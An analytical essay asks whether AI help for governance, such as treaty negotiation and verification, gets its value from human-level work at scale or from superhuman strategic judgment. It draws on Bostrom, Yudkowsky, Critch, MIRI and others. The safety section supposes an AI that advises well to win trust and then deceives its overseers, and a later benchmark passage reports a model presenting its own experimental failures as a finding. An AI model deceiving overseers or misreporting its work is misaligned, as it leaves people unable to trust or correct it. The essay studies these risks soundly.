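# Scale or superhuman insight: what governance needs from AI assistance

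## The question and its terms

Governance support is the use of AI to help people make, negotiate, monitor or enforce laws, policies and agreements, while people keep the authority to decide. It can help in two ways. An AI system can do work that competent professionals already do, such as reading, translating and checking records, but much faster and in far larger amounts. Or it can supply better judgment than any human has about which course to take. Researchers who write about AI and catastrophic risk disagree about which of these provides most of the value. This matters in practice because a government that needs more reading and translation can use weaker, and so less dangerous, systems than one that needs superhuman strategic judgment.

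### A ministry with an agreement to negotiate

Suppose a foreign ministry has to negotiate an agreement on machines that make DNA to order. Medical laboratories need these machines, but a malicious buyer could use them to build a pandemic virus. Forty governments take part in the talks, and once the agreement is in force, the ministry will also have to check whether the others are complying. That gives the ministry five jobs, and for each it can ask whether it is short of labour or of ideas.

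The ministry first has to read several thousand pages of positions from governments, companies and scientific bodies. Any trained desk officer can read a submission and report what its sender wants, but the ministry has too few officers and too few weeks to read them all. It also lacks the labour to translate the drafts. Some legal terms need a careful specialist, and the ministry employs such specialists, but not enough to translate a new draft into a dozen languages overnight.

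Searching for acceptable terms is a mixed case. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a paper on AI applications that could reduce the risk of catastrophe, lists reasons why negotiators miss the best deal open to them: they have little time, there are many parties, and they cannot share information openly. It suggests tools that explore a large range of possible agreements and examine what different coalitions might think of them. That range can be too large for people to examine. A draft with twenty open clauses, and three possible wordings for each, allows about 3.5 billion packages. A diplomat who could judge one package a minute would need more than 6,000 years to get through them. Ten thousand copies of a system that matched the diplomat's speed and quality would need about eight months, and much less if they skipped unpromising packages. Up to this point, the problem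 is a shortage of labour. It becomes a shortage of ideas if none of the 3.5 billion packages is acceptable, because someone then has to think of a clause that nobody has proposed.

Monitoring is part of treaty verification, in which parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Much of the work consists of comparing sales records, customs declarations and laboratory logs, and the ministry is again limited more by staff than by method. Forethought adds that both sides might trust an AI arms inspector not to leak sensitive information about the sites it examined, a benefit distinct from labour or ideas.

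The last job is deciding whether to sign. More workers can help prepare the file, but one minister has to make the decision. The right choice depends on how rival governments will behave over the next ten or twenty years, how cheap the machines become, and whether a weak agreement now would block a stronger one later. Here the ministry does lack ideas, or at least foresight, and people disagree about whether any intelligence, however great, could supply it.

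### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers terms for this difference. He uses "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general fields, and distinguishes three forms of it.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. In Bostrom's example, one running at ten thousand times human speed would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system. Firms and academic fields are weak versions of this, and they do best on problems that split into parts that different people can work on and verify separately. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by a margin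 like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the difference with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The first two correspond to a scale advantage, the value of doing human-level work faster, more cheaply or in many copies. The analysis is still of the quality a competent professional would produce. Only baking better cakes corresponds to insight, which in governance means superhuman strategic judgment, the ability to choose long-range courses of action better than the best human individuals or teams can.

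Greater speed and greater numbers help with different kinds of work. In the same guide's example, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. Forty translations can be divided among forty translators, but speed helps more with a long legal argument in which every step depends on the last. Neither will shorten the wait for replies from the other thirty-nine governments.

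Bostrom sets his thresholds so high that he would not count even a 50 per cent rise in the world's population as a step to collective superintelligence. A ministry with ten thousand copies of a competent analyst would fall far short of his definition but still have more analytical labour than any foreign ministry has ever had. So the case for scale does not depend on superintelligence in any form.

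He also describes problems that sheer numbers may never solve, which have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that anyone could verify separately. He tentatively includes some kinds of strategic thinking. The decision whether to sign fits this description fairly well, but translation does not fit it at all.

Bostrom plays down the difference between the forms in one respect, arguing that any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019) called this conclusion odd, giving vastly speeded-up intelligence as his example. The dispute matters little for the ministry because its conference opens in the spring, and a system that reads fast will not be a great strategist by then, even if it might one day invent one.

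### Where scale shades into insight

The line between scale and superhuman insight is less clear than the baker example suggests. Suppose the ministry's monitoring system reads every order that two hundred DNA suppliers received in five years. It finds thirty harmless-looking orders, from different buyers in nine countries, that together make up most of the genome of a banned virus. No analyst would have found this pattern, because no one could have kept track of so many orders. Yet each step (read the order, identify the fragment, compare it with the others) is ordinary work, and an analyst who receives the thirty orders can confirm the finding in an afternoon.

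Some writers go further and doubt that quality superintelligence is a separate category. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion thread attached to the reading guide, raises the point that a human can carry out, very slowly, any computation a machine can, so a quality superintelligence might just be a radically faster one. This is right in principle but of little use to a minister, because a clerk could not work through a billion steps by hand in a lifetime, and doing so would not explain why the result was correct. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman liken speed superintelligence to a processor's clock speed and collective superintelligence to parallel computing. They call quality superintelligence "not well defined" and presume that it emerges once speed and parallelism pass some threshold. In their view,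 Newton got further than Archimedes because he had more predecessors to build on, not because he was cleverer.

However, more scientists have not reliably produced more insight. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted major advances in four published lists and reported that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as much as the number of scientists rose. He blamed poor organisation, while others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. This informal count cannot settle the matter, but it is a reason to doubt that ten thousand copies of a good analyst would, by themselves, match a great strategist.

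A more practical test is whether a person can check the result. An output is checkable if a person can judge its quality without waiting years for its effects. Barak and Edelman separate work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, from strategies, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. A person can check the thirty suspicious orders, but mostly cannot check advice to sign the agreement, even from an adviser of ordinary ability. Some insight is checkable too. If an AI proposed a clause that no diplomat would have thought of but every delegation found acceptable, its value would be clear within a week.

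### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who favour scale tend to treat three claims as one. The most modest is that most of the value governments now get from AI comes from scale. This claim is about systems already in use, so records of their use can confirm or refute it.

A much stronger claim is that human-level work at scale is enough to avert the worst outcomes. Forethought describes one way this could happen. Sometimes all the decision-makers would be happy with an agreement if they could trust the others to follow it, and better verification would remove that obstacle. But the hours a ministry saves on reading are not evidence that it will get its agreement, since the talks could still collapse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejects the claim because he thinks survival requires a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents anyone else from building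 an AI that destroys the world.

The remaining claim is that insight would add little even if it were available. Barak and Edelman argue for something close to this. They say that predicting further ahead takes more skill and more data, until events become so chaotic that the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. They present this as more likely true than false, and they were writing about whether AI systems could seize control from humans, which is a different problem from advising a ministry. Even if returns diminish, slightly better judgment would be valuable in a decision about a pandemic, and forecasting contests give some idea of how much improvement is still possible.

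A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, and the combination affects what they should want a government to do. Someone who believes that scale is sufficient may still expect a superhuman strategist to do better, and must then decide whether the improvement justifies the danger. Someone who believes that scale is insufficient and that insight would add little should expect no form of AI advice to prevent the catastrophe, and should want the money spent on something else.

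### Why the answer matters for safety

An AI system that can out-think the statesmen on the other side of a negotiation can probably also out-think the officials who supervise it. Bostrom compares humans facing a superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

Barak and Edelman consider the problem within a single firm. In their "AI advisor" model, the system proposes a decision and explains how it would improve something people can measure, such as market share, and a human then decides. In their "AI CEO" model, the system chooses a long-term strategy that has no short justification. They compare it to a queen sacrifice in chess, which may be explainable only through an enormous tree of moves and replies. The firm benefits only if it keeps following the strategy, so its owners have to trust the system blindly.

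The ministry could face the same problem. Suppose its system recommends signing an agreement that looks bad and can't give a reason that a person could follow. If the minister refuses, she gains nothing from the system's superior judgment. If she signs on trust, she keeps the authority to decide in name only, and the system is no longer just supporting governance. A long record of good advice would help, and Forethought suggests that trusted systems with strong track records could bring the parties' expectations closer together. But decisions of this size are rare and their results take years to appear, so the record would grow slowly. A system that meant to deceive its overseers would also have every reason to advise well until the decision that mattered to it.

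Scale has its own dangers. Ten thousand analysts produce more than any staff can read, so officials would end up checking samples. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain power and keep it. A government therefore needs to know the capability requirement of each job, meaning the least ability a system must have for the job to be worth giving to it. That level is plainly much lower for reading and translation than for grand strategy, but it is harder to say how much danger comes with each level.

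### What "human-level" means in late 2026

General-purpose AI models already match or exceed professionals on many bounded tasks, so "human-level" no longer refers to a future system. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. In the first round, in September 2025, expert graders making blind comparisons rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professionals' 47.6% of the time, according to the news site Gizmodo.

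Later results are stronger. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave 12 licensed accountants four month-end closing tasks, which required finding the right numbers in a company's files. The accountants averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Each took it under ten minutes, while most human attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The sample is small, and Barton works for Mercor, which has a commercial interest in such tests. The files also contained traps meant to defeat AI models, and the accountants had no colleagues to ask. Barton says that the tasks measured what models do best.

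AI models complete a smaller share of longer jobs, but that share has risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, the best model completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. The index leaves out conversations with clients and assignments that run for months, which make up much of diplomacy.

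AI models are still weaker at work that requires judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its own staff, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and it reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Such scores go out of date quickly. Claude Fable 5.2, the model behind the 41.3%, completed about twice as many freelance projects as Astra. But a ministry would want to know whether models still made that kind of mistake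 before it let one interpret gaps in another country's records.

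## The argument that only superhuman ability changes the outcome

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for rejecting human-level work as a sufficient remedy in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of arguments for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about any subject at least as well as people can, to kill everyone. The part that bears on governance comes down to four premises:

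1. Several developers will become able to build an AI that destroys the world, and one of them will build it unless something prevents them all.
2. Preventing them all takes a very large effect on the world.
3. If people could produce that effect unaided, they would already have done so.
4. An AI that produces it must therefore find something that people could not, and a system that can do this is too capable to be safe by virtue of weakness.

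He concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI weak enough to be harmless could not stop every other project.

Yudkowsky demands this much partly because he expects there to be little time. In online dialogues with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, in September 2021, he guessed that in the best case three months to two years would pass between a few developers having AGI and too many having it. Somebody would have to use that time to change the situation permanently. His usual example is an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines to melt every GPU, the type of chip that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to show roughly how much power the real act would need.

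He contrasts this with a weak intervention, in a passage that the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). In the example, someone sets GPT-4, an OpenAI language model then unreleased, loose on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. Yudkowsky grants that this would be "cool", but says it would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Even if it did, an open-source group might destroy the world a year after that. Better arguments would persuade some people, but he needs something that also stops the developers who remain unpersuaded.

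The same complaint applies to many proposals that make AI safe by having it do very little. When Ngo suggested training systems that lose track of long tasks, Yudkowsky asked what anyone would do with an intelligence weakened that way. If a rock could save the world, he said, he could build "a very safe rock". At the opposite extreme, *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes a superintelligent AI buried deep underground, with no network connection or human contact, that could do no harm but would be useless.

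### One act or many contributions

Part of Yudkowsky's conclusion follows from the definition of a pivotal act. The post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* defends a deliberately strict definition. It warns against calling something pivotal just because it is "an input into a large pool of goodness" that has many other inputs. An oracle for mathematical proofs, for example, would advance mathematics but be only one such input.

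Nearly all governance support is an input of this kind. A system that reads forty governments' submissions overnight helps a ministry negotiate, and the negotiation may produce an agreement. Under the strict definition, the system can never be pivotal, however much it contributes. So even if no weak act is pivotal, many weak contributions might together change the outcome. One commenter on Critch's post objected that the definition stops people from asking which small shifts would together move the equilibrium. Ngo made a similar complaint in 2021, saying that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default".

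Another commenter answered that complicated plans have more points at which they can fail. This is a fair warning about plans in which every step has to work. A plan with ten such steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. But safeguards can also overlap. Five independent safeguards that each fail half the time will all fail together only about 3 per cent of the time. An AI treaty would have some of both, since every major power has to sign, but several methods of finding a hidden data centre can back each other up.

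### Known measures that nobody has carried out

The weakest of the four premises is that people would already have acted if they could. Yudkowsky told Ngo that "if it didn't require superintelligence, we could go do that thing right now". That follows if the only thing missing is an idea, but governments also leave known measures undone because they require too much labour or because the parties do not trust one another to comply. For example, no government could pay enough inspectors to read every log from every large data centre. An AI of ordinary ability might make such inspections practical without thinking of anything new, which is the kind of help Forethought expects from cheap and abundant analysis.

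Another reason Yudkowsky thinks people cannot act unaided is that they face opponents of about equal ability who do not want the problem solved. Outmatching those opponents may well take superhuman AI, but another way to deal with them is to reach an agreement.

Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about agreements directly in a later exchange in the same series. Ngo proposed ranking governance measures by how much "competent power" they would need. His scale ran from the bans on chemical and biological weapons, through the response to COVID, nuclear non-proliferation, climate policy and the Apollo programme, up to the two world wars. He guessed that the United States and China could keep every other country from leading in AI with about the effort that went into banning chemical and biological weapons, and that a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy would take about as much as the fight against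 climate change. He called these guesses "wild speculations".

Yudkowsky thought the first guess was wholly false and that the effort required would be closer to that of the First World War. He argued that people found chemical weapons awful and nobody was making a fortune from the factories. AI is profitable, and a ban would require many American allies to close chip plants and data centres, which he did not expect them to do without credible military threats. Carl Shulman, another participant, agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than a chemical weapons ban. He added that the Soviet Union had built the largest biological weapons programme in history after agreeing to give such weapons up, and that the United States could not even be sure the programme existed.

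Shulman also pointed out, more hopefully, that the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends on one maker of lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML. If dangerous AI needs a great deal of computing power, governments can limit the number of rivals by limiting who gets it. If it needs very little, control becomes much harder. Yudkowsky partly changed his mind and conceded that locking down AI chips might take First World War levels of cooperation rather than Second World War levels. But he worried that other countries would copy the supply chain. Shulman estimated that if ASML and its suppliers disappeared, the world could not replace them within two years but could within ten, and Yudkowsky found this reasonable.

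The participants in this exchange were discussing a known measure, control of the chips, rather than looking for a new idea. They disagreed about how much effort it would take and whether governments would make that effort. Yudkowsky said that an effort on the scale of the Second World War "starts to buy significant amounts of time", but he did not believe that governments would come anywhere near it. So by his own account, people could do something substantial without superhuman help if governments were willing to make the effort.

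Ngo moved closer to his view on this point. Ngo expected governments and society to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into COVID, and possibly as much as into climate change. On reflection, he decided that his own measures needed too much effort to justify his initial optimism about governance.

### Critch's alternative to a single actor

Critch accepts that no weak act is pivotal, but he draws the different lesson that no single laboratory, state or AI system should try to bring about the whole change alone. He distinguishes a pivotal outcome, a change that puts humanity on a safer path, from how people reach it. In a pivotal act, one institution imposes the change, whereas in what he calls a pivotal process, many states and companies each carry out part of it.

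Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Some companies might design the emitters, while governments install them in their own territory. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that this would be enough to make the world safe.

Critch also thinks that planning a pivotal act makes the danger worse. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) criticises the idea that one developer should use safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. A laboratory known to want this would frighten its competitors into hurrying to build AGI first. It would also need staff willing to break property laws and cross borders, and its chief executive might come to fear them. If Critch is right, Yudkowsky cannot treat the hostility of rival developers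 as fixed, because planning a pivotal act against them helps cause it.

Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter on Critch's post pointed out that the emitters would amount to missiles, so a false alarm would launch one, and acting on a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia would mean firing into another country. A third noted that computers would have to do most of the monitoring, and that a superhuman hacker could probably break into any system complex enough to recognise rogue AI.

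These are serious objections to the immune system, but weaker ones to cooperation in general. Inspectors enforcing a treaty that limits large data centres before anyone builds a rogue AI would not need to defeat one. The treaty would still need the consent of every country that could build such a data centre. Critch argues that trying to cooperate is safer and more practical than leaving everything to one institution, though he does not predict that humanity will succeed.

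A commenter on the same post pointed out that "safer" can mean either less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. When American regulators blocked COVID tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. A government that uses AI only to sort documents is safer in the first sense. Yudkowsky's challenge is about the second, so listing the dangers that weak systems avoid doesn't answer it.

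### What the superhuman ability would be for

Even if Yudkowsky is right that only a superhuman system can do enough, it doesn't follow that governments need superhuman strategic advice. His own example, nanomachines that melt GPUs, is a feat of engineering. One commenter who defended pivotal acts suggested a less destructive one, in which AGI builds working copies of human brains and people then run thousands of very fast copies of their best thinkers. The copies would monitor AI projects worldwide and intervene before anything dangerous happened. This plan uses superhuman ability to make the copies. After that, human-level minds monitor the projects and make the decisions, and their advantage is scale, since they work quickly and in large numbers.

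It is also unclear how far a system can exceed people in one field without becoming dangerous in others. Ngo pointed out that AIs had beaten humans at chess, Go and StarCraft while remaining useless for almost anything else. He thought that a system trained only to understand the world and answer questions might become much better at this than people without learning to pursue goals of its own, and he suggested using it to speed up research on AI safety. Yudkowsky answered that abilities carry over from one task to another, so a system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, whether or not its makers wanted that. He thought safety research was an especially dangerous task to give an AI, because it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

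He allowed one exception. If a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, a fairly shallow system might produce it, and he would immediately make that the main line of research. His claim is therefore that nobody has found a safe result that is also sufficient, not that every superhuman result requires a dangerous mind. One good example would refute him, but the lack of one is limited evidence, because people have mostly looked for single acts and not for combinations of smaller ones.

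### Political will and the value of delay

Even a treaty that is cheap to run and easy to verify will fail if governments don't want it. Yudkowsky told Ngo that political coordination gets harder the more countries it involves, the more complete their agreement must be, and the less their leaders and populations want the result. Ten thousand AI analysts can lower the cost of inspections, but they cannot make a government give up an industry it regards as the source of its future wealth and military strength. Better detection would have exposed the Soviet weapons programme and might have deterred it, but the Soviet government would still have wanted the weapons.

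MIRI warns that even with clear proof of danger, the will to halt AI development worldwide may be lacking, and that shutting AI down will cost more as the economy comes to depend on it. Ngo was more hopeful in 2021. He expected the case for action to become much stronger as researchers found more compelling examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, because close, concrete problems are easier to understand and solve. If he is right, experiments and accidents will create most of the will to act, and AI analysts can help by documenting them, though this is a smaller contribution than most supporters of scale have in mind.

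Another objection is that a treaty only buys time. Yudkowsky argues that restraint by powerful actors only delays the point at which weaker ones can build the same thing, unless progress in hardware and software stops completely. But melting every GPU would also only buy time, unless the nanomachines kept destroying new ones indefinitely. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which sets out the wider case for doom as a series of premises, includes a breakthrough in global coordination among the things that could prevent disaster. It also accepts that a pause achieved in "some other way" could replace a pivotal act if it lasted as long as researchers needed. It rates such a breakthrough as very unlikely to come in time.

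MIRI says that making superintelligence safe could easily take several generations of researchers, but Shulman estimates that losing the existing chip supply chain would set the world back two to ten years. A treaty to maintain the pause would therefore have to keep anyone from building a second supply chain for decades. Cheap monitoring would be most useful for this, because the work would never end and governments would be tempted to cut its budget once the danger no longer felt new.

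### MIRI's case for a worldwide halt

MIRI's own proposal is political. *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky reviewed, calls for an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence and tight control over what is needed to build it. The ban would last until scientists agree that they can build superintelligence without destroying humanity. MIRI argues that rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term.

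As a first step, MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch", the ability to shut down advanced AI projects or impose a general ban. Governments would have to identify the relevant parties, track the hardware, and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored and secured sites. They would also need plans and a chain of command for a shutdown. MIRI hopes this will attract wider support than a full ban, because it would also help with smaller accidents, such as a flood of misinformation from bots during a health emergency.

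People already know how to do most of this work. Keeping a register of chips and inspecting secured sites takes a lot of competent labour, and finding hidden sites may be technically difficult, but MIRI does not say that any of it requires superhuman intelligence. It says instead that humanity must show "collective resolve". So the organisation most closely associated with the argument against weak acts now puts its hope in a measure that people would carry out.

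MIRI has not withdrawn the earlier argument. It still holds that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, and it rejects plans to use unaligned AI for the job. If that is right, nobody can yet safely build the powerful AI that was supposed to perform the pivotal act, and a ban is the better option even if governments are unlikely to agree to one. A government that accepted this view could still use weaker systems to track chips and read inspection reports, but it could not wait for a superhuman AI to work out how to bring about the ban, because the ban would forbid building one.

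## The argument that most value comes from human-level work at scale

Governments that accepted a worldwide ban on superintelligence might still get most of what AI can offer them, for two separate reasons. First, competent analysis becomes much more valuable when it is abundant, because people can attempt things that used to take too much labour. Second, judgment better than the best human's would add little, because the distant future is so unpredictable.

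### What abundant analysis makes possible

In Forethought's paper on AI tools, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt expect approaches that once took too much labour to become practical as AI does more intellectual work, and they advise people to plan for "abundant cognition". One such approach is searching through billions of possible treaty packages. Another is a knowledge database that works out what each new piece of information implies for the rest of its contents and flags where someone may need to rethink the strategy.

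The foreign ministry in the DNA talks could use a database like that. Suppose its policy rests on 2,000 assumptions, such as which governments will accept inspections, and it receives 500 documents a day. Checking every document against every assumption would take a million comparisons a day. Each comparison is easy, but at one a minute they would fill the working day of about 2,100 officers. No ministry attempts this. Officers rely on memory instead and catch only some of the conflicts.

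Low prices also change which work is worth doing. Suppose one customs record in 10,000 reveals a violation, and finding a violation is worth $100,000 to the ministry. Reading a record is then worth $10 on average. The ministry should leave the records unread if an analyst costs $50 a record, but have an AI system read them all if it costs ten cents a record, even if the system is no better than the analyst. The ministry benefits by finding violations it would otherwise have missed. It saves nothing on wages, because nobody was reading the records before.

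AI can also tailor analysis to each person at scale. *Where AI Provides Value* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points out that advertisers already do this. Forethought suggests that a contact-tracing app could process detailed information about each user and give that person individual advice about exposure to a disease. A good doctor can already do this for one patient, but no health service has enough doctors to do it for every citizen.

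Human-level tools can also be ready earlier than superhuman ones. Forethought argues that when AI is improving quickly, developing a protective capability a few months sooner can determine whether it arrives before the danger it addresses. A mediocre system for screening DNA orders that is ready before AI can help design a virus may do more good than an excellent one that comes afterwards. One country or company can also build such a tool alone, while delaying a dangerous technology may need wide agreement.

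However, adding more analysis has diminishing returns. If the talks take ten months, of which the ministry spends four on analysis and six waiting for other governments, instant analysis would cut them to six months, and adding analysts after that would not shorten them further. Forethought advises looking for ways to use abundant analysis to get around the remaining bottlenecks. The ministry might, for instance, model the likely objections to a draft so that it needs fewer rounds of replies. Whether that works depends on how well the models represent the other governments, which even extensive reading does not guarantee.

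Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's paper supports the view that scale is worth a great deal, but it does not claim that human-level work is enough. The tasks they would automate first are frequent and self-contained, with clear inputs and outputs, unlike the decision to sign a treaty. But their list of useful tools also includes high-quality forecasting and AI that tackles hard philosophical questions directly. They leave open how much value better judgment would add.

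### How far numbers can improve judgment

Some of that better judgment may come from scale. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) argues that limits on attention, memory and computation restrict human foresight, and that large language models (LLMs) may ease these limits. A model can draw on millions of comparable cases, while a person has a few decades of experience. Combining forecasts from several models can improve accuracy further because their random errors partly cancel out.

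Averaging does not cancel out mistakes that all the models share. Suppose that every analyst overestimates a probability by 5 percentage points and also has a random error of about 10 points. One analyst's typical error is then about 11 points. Averaging a hundred estimates reduces this to about 5 points, and averaging ten thousand barely reduces it further. Copies of one model probably share many mistakes because they have the same training. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* describes a shift from individual human error to systematic model error, and says that the gain in accuracy should depend on the setting.

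A government that wants to remove the last 5 points needs a better analyst rather than more analysts. The value of that improvement then matters.

### Diminishing returns in long-range strategy

Barak and Edelman think superhuman insight is less useful the further ahead people have to plan. They imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. They expect the AI engineers to be very useful, but the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human with the same tools. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman intuition for business, but they see no evidence for one in the successes of deep learning up to 2022, when they wrote.

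They compare long-range strategy to weather forecasting, where complex computer models do much better than simple ones over days but lose that advantage at longer ranges. They also cite Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. He advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between, where effort can improve the forecast.

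To put numbers on the analogy, suppose that a small error in what an analyst knows about rival governments doubles every month, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a certain size. If a better analyst starts with an error a thousand times smaller, her forecast stays useful for about ten months longer, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. An error a million times smaller would add about twenty months. In general, dividing the initial error by *k* adds log₂(*k*) doubling times, so each extra month requires halving the initial error again.

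This depends on how quickly errors double, which nobody has measured for politics. If they double every year, the same thousandfold improvement extends the forecast by ten years, about as long as the ministry needs. The rate also differs between questions. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) calls it far-fetched that anyone could name the president of the United States 25 years ahead, but less far-fetched that someone could predict slow-moving things, such as national borders, the spread of nuclear weapons, or countries' rankings by GDP. The ministry's decision involves both kinds of question. The price of DNA machines may follow a steady trend for decades, while the next government of a hostile neighbour may depend on a scandal that has not happened yet.

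Weather is also a poor model for things that accumulate. A storm has little effect on next year's weather, but a laboratory or an alliance founded this year may still be growing in twenty years. A strategist who picked the right ones could gain a lasting advantage without predicting many particular events. Barak and Edelman could reply that following simple rules secures most of this advantage, since everyone knows that investing in research is worthwhile. But choosing which research to invest in is harder, and a better strategist would presumably choose better.

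### The Swedish test scores

If the key to leadership were processing large amounts of information quickly, a skill AI has in abundance, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% on tests of that skill. They compare this expectation with the army entrance exam scores of Swedish men in various occupations, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The third column gives the distance above the population average in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

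| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
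| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher than politicians and the heads of large firms, although Barak and Edelman think the leaders' jobs require them to look further ahead. No group comes close to the top 0.1%, which would be about three standard deviations above average.

This is weak evidence for their claim. The army marks recruits from 1 to 9, and even a 9 is only about two standard deviations above average, so the table could not have shown a group three standard deviations above. Chief executives' scores also rise with firm size, as their pay does, which suggests that the skill is worth more where the decisions are bigger. Above all, the table records only who gets each job, so it can't show whether people with higher scores do it better. Voters choose mayors for many reasons, and a higher-scoring mayor might still govern better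 than a lower-scoring one. Barak and Edelman answer that firms pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. Even if that is right, it concerns differences of about one standard deviation between people, and is little evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

They also question whether anyone can build a superhuman strategist. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding it for results. If a plan has a 5% chance of reaching a dead end at each step, only about 0.6% of hundred-step plans earn a reward to learn from. A foreign ministry can't replay a war the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move. This is a good reason to expect strategic skill to come later than coding skill, but it doesn't show that strategic skill would be useless once it came.

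### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but base it on the limits of particular tasks. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits on human ability, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. Faster thinking helps most with chess, but he concludes that "most tasks aren't like chess". Better medicine, for example, also needs facts that nobody has yet, which thinking harder does not supply by itself.

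In forecasting and persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor believe, most of what remains is irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no forecaster could remove because the event itself is uncertain. They think humans are already close to that limit. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply, quotes the two predictions they draw from this:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.
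- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The prediction about persuasion is narrower than it may look, since most persuasion does not ask people to harm themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor offered such predictions so that others could check whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, and AI forecasters have since come close to the best humans, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*

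The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting skill, makes the idea of irreducible error precise. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is:

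*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the irreducible error, and (*q* − *p*)² is the forecaster's own error. If a rival government has a 0.3 probability of signing a treaty, even a superhuman forecaster can do no better than say 0.3 and expect a score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.4, ten percentage points off, can expect 0.22, which is only 0.01 worse.

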